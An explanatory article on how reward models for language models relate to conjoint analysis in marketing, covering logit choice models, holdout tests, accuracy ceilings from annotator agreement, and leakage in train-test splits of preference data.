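# Do Reward Models Predict Human Choices? Holdout Tests and Their Validity

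## What do conjoint analysis and reward modelling have in common?

Conjoint analysis is a survey method in which people rate or choose among described products, and researchers infer from their answers how much they value each product attribute. It came from mathematical psychology, and marketing researchers adopted it in the early 1970s to help firms decide what to make and what to charge. A reward model scores an AI system's responses. Developers usually train it on people's choices between responses, so that the responses people preferred score higher, and then use the scores instead of asking people again.

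Conjoint analysis and reward modelling developed in different fields, but they share a statistical model of choice. Researchers usually check both by leaving some recorded choices out of the estimation and seeing whether the model predicts them. Marketing researchers have argued for decades over how much this check proves, and the same question applies to reward models.

### A product choice and a response choice

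*Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Eggers, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical firm that wants to sell e-book readers and does not know which features buyers care about. A respondent in its survey sees a white reader with 4 GB of storage and a 7-inch screen, a black reader with 8 GB and a 6-inch screen, and a third option, "I would not buy any of these". The respondent picks one, then sees another set with the features reshuffled. The most common range was 11 to 15 sets, used in 14 of the 42 *Journal of Marketing Research* studies that Eggers and colleagues reviewed.

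In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents repeatedly pick one product from a small set. Earlier conjoint studies mostly asked people to rate one product at a time. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), the field moved away from ratings partly because picking one option is closer to how people buy things.

The analyst estimates partworths from the choices. A partworth is the contribution of one attribute level to a product's utility, meaning its overall attractiveness to the person choosing. In a simulated data set of 200 respondents, Eggers and colleagues estimate partworths of 0.440 for 16 GB of storage, −0.051 for 8 GB and −0.389 for 4 GB. For screens, they estimate 0.446 for 6 inches, −0.049 for 5 inches and −0.397 for 7 inches. The partworths within each attribute sum to zero, so a level with a negative partworth is worse than the average level on offer but not necessarily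 bad. A product's utility is the sum of its partworths.

A response comparison looks simpler. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks for help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator, whose judgement the developers record, prefers the first. Some developers collect rankings instead. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split the rankings into pairs.

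*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers add a small output layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters until the chosen responses tend to score above the rejected ones. The number serves as the utility, but the method doesn't produce a list of partworths. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) explicitly treat the prompt as the context of the choice, each response as an item, and the candidate responses as the assortment.

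### Random utility and the logit formula

People are not perfectly predictable, so a model of choice needs room for error. Random utility theory provides it by splitting the utility of an option A into two parts:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V is the systematic part of utility, which the analyst can explain from what is known about the option. In conjoint analysis it is the sum of the partworths. The random part, ε, covers everything else. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 for choices between two stimuli, and the economist Daniel McFadden extended it in 1974 to choices among many options. In *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (1999), Hensher, Louviere and Swait argue that nearly all conjoint methods are special cases of random utility theory. They add that the randomness need not be in the consumer, since a perfectly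 consistent person would still look random to an analyst who omitted or mismeasured some of the influences on the choice.

The person picks whichever option has the higher U. So A beats B when V(A) + ε(A) exceeds V(B) + ε(B), which rearranges to

ε(B) − ε(A) < V(A) − V(B)

The analyst cannot observe the errors and can only give a probability that this holds, which requires an assumption about how the errors vary. The usual one is that they are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The choice is largely one of convenience. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, uses the fact that the difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution: the probability that it falls below a value z is 1 / (1 + e^(−μz)), where μ is larger the less the errors vary. Putting V(A) − V(B) in place of z gives the logit choice probability:

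P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[V(A) − V(B)])) = e^(μV(A)) / (e^(μV(A)) + e^(μV(B)))

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by e^(μV(A)) gives the second form, which extends easily to larger sets of options. The highest of several Gumbel-distributed utilities is also Gumbel-distributed, so the choice is still a comparison of two utilities, A's and the highest among the other options. The denominator gains one term for each extra option.

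Reward modellers know the two-option case by another name. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength p and set the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and this is the logit formula with μ equal to 1. Training a reward model then means choosing parameters that make the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons, as small as possible:

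loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]))]

The term in brackets is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A conjoint analyst who fits partworths by maximum likelihood does the same calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward-model formula as a binary logit, the standard economic model of a yes-or-no choice.

For example, suppose two e-book readers have the same colour and price, but one has 16 GB and a 6-inch screen and the other has 8 GB and a 5-inch screen. The partworths above sum to 0.886 for the first and −0.100 for the second, a difference of 0.986. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that a respondent offered only those two would pick the first. If a reward model scores response A at 2.3 and response B at 1.3, the difference is 1.0 and the probability of choosing A is again 0.73, from 1 /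 (1 + e^(−1)).

The logit model assumes that the random parts of different options are independent. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) warns that when they are correlated, the model cannot correctly predict what people would choose from a changed set of options. Two near-copies of the same answer, for example, have correlated random parts, since whatever the model has missed about one it has probably missed about the other.

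### What the choices cannot reveal

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a developer could add any amount to the score of every response to a given prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, without changing any predicted probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition about preference data. Scores of 7 for a poem and 3 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for comparing scores across the two domains.

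A forced choice between two responses has no fixed reference point. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so two excellent responses and two dreadful ones produce the same loss if that difference is the same. Conjoint analysis partly solves this problem by including the option of buying nothing in every choice set. That option means the same thing each time, so its utility (−0.532 in the e-reader data) gives the other options a fixed reference point. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference option in this way makes the best-fitting reward function unique.

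Scale is the size of utility differences relative to random error, and it determines how confident the predicted probabilities are. In the logit formula μ always multiplies V, so analysts can estimate only their product from the data. For example, a utility difference of 1.0 with μ at 1 and a difference of 0.5 with μ at 2 both give a predicted probability of 0.73. Analysts therefore fix μ at 1, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists that convention among the assumptions that produce the Bradley-Terry formula. The estimated scores then absorb the scale, so large gaps between them may mean that people care a great deal, or only that they answered consistently.

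A second source of data helps, but only with the ratio between the two scales. Hensher and colleagues cite a study by Takayuki Morikawa of intercity travel in the Netherlands, which compared actual choices between rail and car with survey answers in which people graded one option against the other. The two sets of partworths were proportional, with the survey's scale 0.27 times that of the real choices. The survey errors therefore had a standard deviation nearly four times as large, by Bierlaire's formula for the error variance, π²/6μ². A researcher who compared the raw partworths would have wrongly concluded that travellers cared much less about every attribute when they answered the survey.

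Shifting and stretching the scores have different effects on what a reward model predicts, with μ held at 1 throughout:

| Scores for A and B | Difference | Probability of choosing A | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 and 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | A |
| 7.3 and 6.3 (5 added to both) | 1.0 | 0.73 | A |
| 4.6 and 2.6 (both doubled) | 2.0 | 0.88 | A |

Doubling a model's scores makes its predictions more confident but doesn't change which option it scores highest. A test that counts only correct picks therefore can't detect when the scores are on the wrong scale, an error that marketing researchers have since measured.

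### Where the analogy gives out

In the e-reader survey, an analyst chooses the attributes. Choice-based studies typically use fewer than seven, according to Eggers and colleagues. A good experimental design shows each level equally often and keeps the attributes uncorrelated, so that the effect of storage can be separated from that of screen size. Reward models, by contrast, score open text. The two answers to the student differ in tone, length, detail and candour at once, and a reward model has to learn from the text which of these differences mattered. Almost every pair of prompt and response is also unique, so training has to estimate a general function of text, whereas a simple choice model could estimate one value per item. What that function can capture depends on where the rejected responses came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists several possible sources, including the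 language model that wrote the preferred response, an earlier version of it, and a generator built to produce bad answers.

Conjoint analysts also usually want partworths for each respondent. A dozen choices per person are too few to estimate these separately, so analysts use hierarchical Bayes, which supplements each respondent's answers with the pattern in the whole sample. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) credits it with better individual estimates from limited data. Most reward models instead pool their annotators and give each response one score for everybody. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and the other half, just as strongly, like short ones. The pooled model will assign length no value, although every annotator cared about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* objects more broadly that a pooled score is not a neutral "human preference", because it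 depends on whose comparisons the developers sampled and on the loss they used to combine them. Pooling also affects scale, because disagreement between people ends up in the random part of the model. Eggers and colleagues suggest this as a reason their pooled e-reader model fits rather poorly.

The last difference is how the estimated model is used. A conjoint model forecasts choices. For a black e-reader with 4 GB and a 6-inch screen at €139, with buying nothing as the only alternative, Eggers and colleagues' partworths predict that 43.7% of people would buy. With 8 GB, the forecast rises to 52.1%. A firm can search for the design with the best forecast, but their fuller example allows only 108 designs, all made of levels that respondents saw. Developers use a reward model as a target for the policy, the language model that they train, or whose outputs they filter, to score well under it.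 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how developers first aggregate annotators' comparisons into one score and then optimise the language model against that score. The policy can write anything, including kinds of text that no annotator ever compared, so a reward model that predicts choices well may not produce a good policy.

### Holdout tasks and two kinds of validity

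A holdout task is a choice left out of the data used to estimate a model, so that the model's prediction can be checked against it. *Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies*, a guide from the conjoint software maker Sawtooth Software, gives an example with three credit cards. One has no annual fee and 15% interest, another costs $30 a year at 12%, and the third costs $60 a year at 9%. They also differ in credit line and frequent-flier terms. The respondent chooses a card, and the analyst checks whether the partworths favoured the same one. The hit rate is the share of held-out choices in which the respondent chose the option the model scored highest. When there are two options, as in most tests of reward models, it is called pairwise accuracy.

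Developers could hold the comparison between the responses that scored 2.3 and 1.3 out of training and use it as a test. The model's prediction would be right if the annotator chose A, with a loss of 0.31, and wrong if the annotator chose B, with a loss of 1.31. Either result would be weak evidence about whether the predicted probability of 0.73 is accurate, since the model itself gave B a 27% chance. Testing that probability takes many held-out pairs with a score gap of about 1.0. If annotators choose the higher-scoring response in around 73 of 100 such pairs, the model has both the order and the scale about right. If they choose it in 95, the order is still right but the predicted probability is too low, and if they choose it in only 55, the probability is far too high. Sawtooth Software recommends the same check for conjoint studies, and advises reducing the scale when the model over-predicts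 the most popular products.

Holdout validity is success at predicting held-out choices of the same kind as those used in estimation. Marketing papers often call it internal validity. *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations* (Green, Helsen and Shandler, 1988), for example, uses the term for tests of how well a model predicts a holdout sample. In causal research, including in medicine and the social sciences, internal validity means that the treatment in a study, and no other difference between the groups, produced the measured effect. A conjoint model can predict held-out choices very well without having internal validity in this causal sense.

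External validity is how well a model predicts choices made in another setting, especially real choices, such as what people buy with their own money or which response they prefer when they need the answer. Good holdout validity does not guarantee external validity, because the holdout task usually comes from the same questionnaire as the choices used to estimate the model and shares its quirks. For example, respondents who give little weight to price because the money is imaginary will do the same in the holdout task, and a model that predicts this will score better on that task.

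## How accurate can any prediction be when people contradict themselves?

Someone who sees the same two refrigerators twice in one survey may pick a different one the second time. A model that makes the same prediction both times must then get one answer wrong, however well it has captured the person's preferences. A hit rate of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it. Researchers need to estimate attainable accuracy, the highest hit rate any model could reach given how inconsistent the choices are, to find out which.

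### Scores other than the hit rate

Conjoint researchers usually report several scores. *validateHOT*, a software package by Schramm and Lichters (2025), computes the hit rate, the average probability the model gave to the chosen option, and several measures of error in predicted market shares.

Suppose 100 people choose between products A and B in a holdout task, and 70 pick A. One model gave A a probability of 0.70 for everybody and another gave it 0.95. Both ranked A first, so both have a hit rate of 70%, but their other scores differ:

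| Score | Model that gave A 0.70 | Model that gave A 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
| Mean absolute error of predicted shares | 0 points | 25 points |
| Average log-likelihood | −0.61 | −0.93 |
| Share of uncertainty explained | 12% | −35% |

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the share of people predicted to choose each option and the share who did. The marketing researcher Joel Huber and colleagues introduced it to supplement hit rates in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993). It is useful for forecasting sales, but errors about individuals can cancel out. If 70 of 100 people choose A, a model that predicts 70 buyers but picks them at random has a share error of zero and an expected hit rate of only 58%. The measure also needs many people to answer the same question, which seldom happens in reward-model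 data.

Log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. Dividing it by the number of choices and reversing the sign gives the reward-model loss. Log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. Each person who chose B adds −1.20 to the first model's total and −3.00 to the second's.

The share of uncertainty explained compares that total with the log-likelihood of a baseline model that knows nothing about the options. A manual page, SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, traces a common version to McFadden (1974):

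share explained = 1 − ln L / ln L₀

Here L is the model's likelihood and L₀ is the baseline's. In the table, the baseline gives each product a probability of 0.5, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69. The index lies between 0 and 1 on the data used to fit the model, but it can be negative on held-out choices. It is negative for the second model, which predicted those choices worse than the baseline did.

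*Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling* (Parady, 2020) defines calibration as the degree to which predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A model that gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two responses shown in random order is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't predict which response people will prefer. Log-likelihood improves with both calibration and the ability to predict which response people will prefer, provided that researchers compute it on choices the model has not seen, but many don't. Of the 226 transport articles in a review that Parady cites, 92% reported how well the model fitted the data and only 18.1% reported any validation measure.

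The first model explains only 12% of the uncertainty, even though it predicts the shares exactly. A model with more information about each person might do better, but inconsistencies in each person's answers would still limit its accuracy.

### From repeated answers to the best possible hit rate

Suppose a person picks A with probability p each time a question comes up, and each answer is independent of the last. A model that knows p should predict A if p is above one half and B if it is below. It can do no better, so

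best hit rate = max(p, 1 − p)

Now ask the question twice. The person picks A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)². Test-retest agreement, the chance that the two answers match, is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, the best hit rate is 0.80, but agreement is only 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

Researchers can't observe p, but they can measure a by repeating questions. Multiplying out the formula for a gives 2a − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1, which equals (2p − 1)². Taking the square root and solving for the larger of p and 1 − p gives

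best hit rate = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and the result is 0.80, as it should be.

Real tests mix easier and harder questions, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the best possible hit rate. Suppose people always give the same answer to 36 of 100 questions and answer the other 64 as if by tossing a coin. They will repeat themselves on all of the 36 and about half of the 64, so agreement is again 68%. The best possible model also gets all of the 36 and about half of the 64 right, so its hit rate is 68%, below the formula's upper bound of 80%.

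The general proof comes from work on a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, this amounts to predicting one answer to a question from another answer to the same question. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that the chance of a mismatch is then at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible prediction. Replacing the chance of a mismatch with 1 − a and solving for the best hit rate, 1 − R, gives the formula above as an upper limit. The best hit rate reaches this limit only if every question is equally uncertain.

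Attainable accuracy also has a lower limit. Agreement on any one question is p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p), a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Attainable accuracy therefore lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, which is between 68% and 80% when agreement is 68%.

All of this assumes independent answers. If people remember what they said and repeat it, agreement rises although their preferences are no clearer. Take p = 0.8 again, and suppose people recall and repeat a quarter of their answers. Agreement becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, and the formula gives a bound of 86%, although nobody could predict these people's fresh answers more than 80% of the time. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues, who review retests of choice surveys, note that a short gap between tests makes respondents more likely to remember their answers, while a long one gives their incomes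 or attitudes time to change. In the studies they cite, the gap ranged from two weeks to two years.

Some people also repeat themselves without considering the options. A respondent who always clicks the first option will look perfectly reliable if the repeated question has the same layout. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, therefore recommends changing the order of the options. With two options swapped, someone who always clicks the first one contradicts themselves every time. Agreement below 50% is a warning here, because independent answers with a constant p can't produce it except by chance in a small sample. The formula would also require the square root of a negative number.

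### Why a model can beat retest agreement

A model's hit rate can be higher than the percentage of repeated answers that match. Suppose people choosing between two options pick option A 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers from the same person will match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. The hit rate is higher because a holdout test compares one noisy answer with a fixed prediction, whereas a retest compares two noisy answers. Conjoint researchers have cited Johnson (1989) for the claim that predictive validity cannot exceed the reliability of the choices, which is wrong if validity means the hit rate and reliability means the percentage of matching answers.

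The claim is close to a correct rule about correlations. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models' scores with human ratings, states that if a model's scores equal the true values, their correlation with the average rating is the square root of that average's reliability. Its highest ceiling, 0.92, corresponds to a reliability of about 0.85. The formula for choices contains the same square root. Suppose a person gives the same answer twice with probability a. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, with the signs assigned at random, the correlation between the person's two answers is 2a − 1. The correlation between a prediction and an answer can be as high as √(2a − 1), which is larger than 2a − 1 unless agreement is perfect or no better than chance.

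The mistake matters when researchers use respondents' low agreement with their own earlier answers to excuse a weak model. Orme sensibly advises repeating at least one holdout task when a study has several, to measure reliability. In his example, the partworths predict only 50% of holdout choices, but respondents also repeat only 50% of their answers. An analyst might conclude that the model is doing about as well as it can, which would be right if each task had two options, because the respondents would be choosing at random.

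Orme's sample task, however, offers four credit cards. *TripScore* extends the formula to K options: *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, gives the ceiling as

best hit rate = (1 + √((K − 1)(Ka − 1))) / K

When respondents choose among four options and repeat their choice 50% of the time, the highest possible prediction accuracy is 68%, if each respondent has one favourite and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. A respondent who picks two options equally often and never picks the others would also have 50% agreement, but the highest possible accuracy would be 50%. The model in Orme's example could therefore be as accurate as possible or 18 points short, and we can't tell which from the agreement figure alone.

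Attainable accuracy also depends on which questions the researcher holds out. If everyone prefers the same product in a task, almost any model can predict their choices accurately. Orme advises against such tasks, and against options so evenly matched that random predictions would get the shares right. He suggests sets of three options with shares of around 50, 30 and 20%. Answers to the first tasks in a survey are the noisiest, so he spaces holdouts through the questionnaire, for instance in the 4th, 8th and 12th positions out of 16.

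### Refrigerators, asked twice

Huber, Wittink, Fiedler and Miller (1991) tested conjoint predictions of 393 respondents' choices among refrigerators. They presented each validation choice twice so they could measure consistency as well as accuracy. The two methods they compared had hit rates of 68.5% and 72.6%. The hit rate ranged from about 58% for the least consistent respondents to about 80% for the most consistent.

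Some of the gradient results from grouping people by whether they repeated their answers, so it doesn't by itself show that the model captured the consistent people's preferences well or that the others had hardly any preferences. If a choice has two options and a person switches, any fixed prediction is right about exactly one of the two answers, so the hit rate is 50% however good the model is. Repeated answers are easier to predict. Suppose everyone independently picks their usual favourite with probability 0.8 each time they answer a question. Of every 100 people, 64 pick their favourite twice and 4 pick the other option twice, so the best model is right about 64 of the 68 who repeated themselves, or 94%. Dividing the answers this way produces hit rates of 94% and 50%, even though everyone in the example is equally reliable.

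Careless respondents probably also gave worse data for estimating their partworths, which would lower their hit rates for a different reason. Inconsistency surely accounts for many of the misses in the refrigerator study, but the breakdown can't show how many. Repeatable answers can also reflect more than preferences, and Huber and colleagues warned about the effect of attribute order.

A developer who drops every comparison on which annotators disagreed will usually report a higher accuracy for the same reward model, because the maximum possible accuracy is higher on the remaining comparisons.

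The 4.1-point difference between the two methods is easier to interpret than either hit rate. Methods tested on the same choices have the same accuracy ceiling, so a researcher can compare them without estimating it. Orme cites work by Keith Chrzan suggesting that about five holdout tasks are often enough to identify the better of two clearly different models, but that small differences may require 15 or more.

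### Whose answer is the model predicting?

For refrigerators, the target was the same person's next answer. Reward models are usually tested on the choice of an annotator drawn at random, which changes the accuracy ceiling. Suppose 70% of annotators each pick response A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% each pick response B with probability 0.9. An annotator drawn at random then picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

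| Target | Agreement between two such answers | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same annotator's next answer | 82% | 90% |
| A random annotator's answer | 55% | 66% |
| The majority answer of five random annotators | 66% | 78% |

A model can reach 90% only if it knows which way each annotator leans. A reward model that gives one score for everybody can reach at most 66% when developers test it on individual answers. Its accuracy looks higher against a majority vote because voting averages out some of the noise, but the minority still has different preferences. Estimating the 90% figure requires annotators to repeat their own comparisons, which some researchers have had them do. Agreement between different annotators helps estimate only the 66% figure.

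Confusing these targets can badly distort the estimated accuracy ceiling. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs in pairs. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers from the same panel therefore agreed on about 57.6% of pairs, so the upper bound on accuracy in predicting another designer's answer is 69.5%.

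Zhu and colleagues report a higher ceiling, 74.1%, and describe it as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. Without that vote, and with ties counted as half right, the splits give about 60%. The correction changes how good their own model looks. A small network that they trained on the designers' choices reached an accuracy of 61.1%, well short of 74.1% but about what one designer achieves against the others. (The comparison is rough, because a majority of five is a slightly easier target than a majority of four with ties.)

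The 74.1% figure is the highest score that any single prediction per pair could get against these five designers' individual votes, because the best such prediction follows their majority. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of how people and vision models categorise images, calculates lower and upper bounds on this kind of ceiling by scoring the human majority vote in place of the model's predictions. By the usual convention, the majority includes each participant's own answer for the upper bound and excludes it for the lower bound.

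The gap can be wide when there are few annotators, because the majority vote partly reflects chance in the same votes it is supposed to predict. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each text's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and the other for testing the model. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a sign of a faulty ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, not as superhuman performance.

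### A reward model with 65% agreement between annotators

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, so they can directly measure the highest accuracy any prediction could reach. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 preference labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels the true reward would give without noise. Even the true reward function would therefore have matched only 66.4% of the noisy labels.

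With human labels the developer has to work from agreement. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators label each of 1,000 response pairs and agree on 650. The upper bound on pairwise accuracy is then

(1 + √(2 × 0.65 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.548) / 2 ≈ 77%

and the lower limit on attainable accuracy is 65%. Sampling error alone puts the true agreement anywhere from about 62% to 68%, which moves the upper bound between 74% and 80%.

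Now suppose the reward model picks the response that a random annotator preferred in 72% of pairs. It beats the agreement between annotators by 7 points, but that doesn't make it better than people at judging responses. It has learned what annotators tend to prefer, while each annotator's answer includes that person's own tastes and slips. Nor does 72% mean that the model misjudges the annotators' usual preference in 28% of pairs. If every pair is equally uncertain, *TripScore* provides a correction, which for two options is

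agreement with the usual preference = (h + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

where h is the measured accuracy and r the ceiling. With h = 0.72 and r = 0.774, the model picks the response that most annotators would prefer in about 90% of pairs.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every comparison is equally uncertain. In *TripScore*'s own data, experts comparing travel plans agreed on 71.69% of comparisons, which gives a ceiling of 83.9% with three possible answers. Correction raises the system's agreement with the experts from 60.29% to 68.9%. As a check, *TripScore* predicts how often all three experts should agree and comes close to the observed 59.0%. But pairwise agreement would be the same if 43% of comparisons were obvious to everyone and the experts were evenly torn between two answers on the rest. All three would then agree on 57.5%, which is also close to the observed rate,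 but the ceiling would be only 72%. With two possible answers, the check cannot test the assumption at all, because pairwise agreement determines how often three annotators agree, whatever the mix of questions.

The accuracy limit is higher when a developer scores the same reward model against the majority vote of three annotators. If each annotator picks the more popular response with probability 0.774, the majority picks it with probability 0.87. An accuracy of 72% would be close to the limit for individual answers, but as much as 15 points below the limit for majority labels.

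## What should be held out: questions, people or sources of responses?

A reward model might predict 72% of held-out choices. If its training data contained the same prompts, annotators and responses, this result shows only that the model can predict missing choices by people it has already seen about text it has already seen. To test whether it also predicts the choices of new people, or choices about new text, researchers have to exclude those people or that text from training entirely.

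### Familiar or new respondents

Conjoint researchers use two kinds of holdout. For in-sample holdouts, the analyst estimates the model from some of each respondent's answers and sets aside a few others for testing. For out-of-sample holdouts, the analyst estimates the model from one group's answers and tests it on a different group's. Chrzan (2015), in *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, explains that in-sample holdouts test whether a model extends to other questions for the same people. Out-of-sample holdouts test whether it extends to other people and other questions at once.

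The choice of what to hold out matters most when the model has separate partworths for each respondent. Someone who picked an Apple tablet in ten tasks will probably pick one in the eleventh, and a model can predict that without capturing how tastes vary in the wider market. Orme warns that such models can fit the same respondents' choices very well and do worse on new people. He also points out that a task is trivial to predict when it includes only one product from a brand the respondent insists on. Shops usually sell several versions from that brand, and the model may have learned nothing about how the person chooses among them. Orme therefore recommends holdout tasks in which several products share a brand or another important feature.

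Out-of-sample tests are more rigorous but expensive, since they can double the number of respondents needed. Orme suggests a cheaper design for a survey of 600 people with 12 tasks each. Tasks 4, 7 and 10 are holdouts, and the other nine are for estimation. The researcher divides the respondents into four blocks of 150 and gives each block a different set of three holdouts, which produces 12 test questions with 150 answers each. After the test, the researcher can add the holdout answers to the estimation data.

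This design does not test predictions for new people, because all 600 respondents contributed to the partworths. To fix this, Orme proposes estimating the model from 450 respondents, predicting the choices of the other 150, and repeating this until each block of 150 has been held out.

### How many questions does a test need?

A researcher with real respondents never knows which model is true, and so can't check whether a holdout test picked the right one. Chrzan therefore used artificial respondents. He took the partworths of 620 people from a study of tablet computers and added a jump in utility for the largest memory size and a bonus for one combination of memory and height. He also added enough random error to match the consistency of respondents in commercial studies. All the artificial respondents completed 20 holdouts, and half of them also completed 10 estimation tasks.

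Chrzan then fitted two models. The true one allowed for both effects. The misspecified one left out the bonus and forced utility to rise with memory in a straight line. He repeated the exercise with effects of 1, 2 and 3 points of utility, and drew samples of 2 to 20 tasks to see how often the true model predicted better:

| Holdout tasks | Medium effect, same people | Medium effect, new people | Large effect, same people | Large effect, new people |
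|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 71% | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 96% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With small effects, the true model outperformed the misspecified one 50% of the time on two in-sample tasks and only 68% of the time on twenty. On new people, it did no better than the misspecified model. Chrzan concluded that "no affordable number of holdout questions" would reliably identify the true model. Even a small effect matters here, since one point of utility turns an even choice between two products into a 73–27 split.

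The true model also won by a statistically significant margin less often than it won at all. With a medium effect and five tasks, it won by such a margin in 31% of in-sample tests and 44% of out-of-sample tests. Chrzan drew all his samples from the same 20 tasks, so his results can't show how much a different 20 would have changed them. Even with large effects, about a third of the individual tasks favoured the wrong model.

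Reward-model tests often contain thousands of pairs, but these may come from far fewer prompts and people. When one annotator ranks nine responses to a prompt, the developer gets 36 pairs, all of which depend on how that person read the prompt.

### What a random split gives away

The simplest test of a reward model splits pairs at random into training and test sets. Transport researchers have also split travel diaries at random, and Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice prediction*, measured the resulting data leakage. People usually travel to work and back the same way, and families travel together. In a six-week diary data set, about 96% of the trips in a random test set had a matching trip in the training set, made by the same person or household and by the same means of transport.

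On Dutch diary data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly predicted the means of transport for 91.4% of trips. Its accuracy fell to 58.3% when Hillel kept all of a person's trips in either the training set or the test set. The accuracy of logistic regression, a much less flexible method, barely changed, from 57.8% to 57.7%, so the random forest's advantage shrank from 34 points to less than one. The researchers who prepared the data had also duplicated the rarer trips to balance it, so copies of the same trip could appear in both sets.

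Reward models are far more flexible than a random forest, and preference data contain similar repetition. Suppose an annotator ranks response A above B and B above C. If those two comparisons are in the training set, the model can correctly predict in the test set that A beats C without having learned what makes A better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when its developers shuffled the pairs from their annotators' rankings into one data set. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together. Similarly, a test needs to keep all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split.

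*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects a mistake of this kind in its own earlier version. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows, one the exact negative of the other, and the researchers split the rows at random. The probe scored 84.5% with this split, but about 60% when they kept each pair's rows together.

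Leaks can also lower a score. Another probe in the same project classified one reply at a time and scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. Paired replies share a conversation but have opposite labels, so the probe tended to give a test reply the label of the other reply.

### Five ways to split preference data

Splitting by prompt removes these leaks but leaves others. What remains depends on what the researcher holds out:

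| Held out of training | What a good score supports | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Filling gaps in existing data | Prompts, responses and annotators' tastes |
| All pairs for a prompt | Predictions for new requests | Annotators' tastes, and the style of each language model that wrote responses |
| All choices by an annotator | Predictions for similar people | Shared instructions, and prompts that other annotators judged |
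| All responses by a language model | Predictions for unfamiliar writing | Prompts and annotators' tastes |
| A whole domain | Predictions for new subjects or standards | Whatever annotators and response writers the domains share |

Holding out prompts is difficult when developers assemble training data from public sources, because those sources may already contain the test prompts. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of about 80,000 training pairs in which 5,402 prompts matched ones in RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. A larger public data set that other developers used had 15,349 such prompts. But when Liu and colleagues removed most of the matches from their set and retrained their two models, their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3.

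A matching prompt reveals the question, but not necessarily which response the benchmark counts as right. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected different preferences from RewardBench's. Their result doesn't show that such overlap is harmless in general, and a benchmark can leak without any overlap if developers keep choosing data and settings that raise their score on it. Liu and colleagues later reached 96.8 with further filtering, and wrote that they couldn't tell whether such high scores reflected overfitting.

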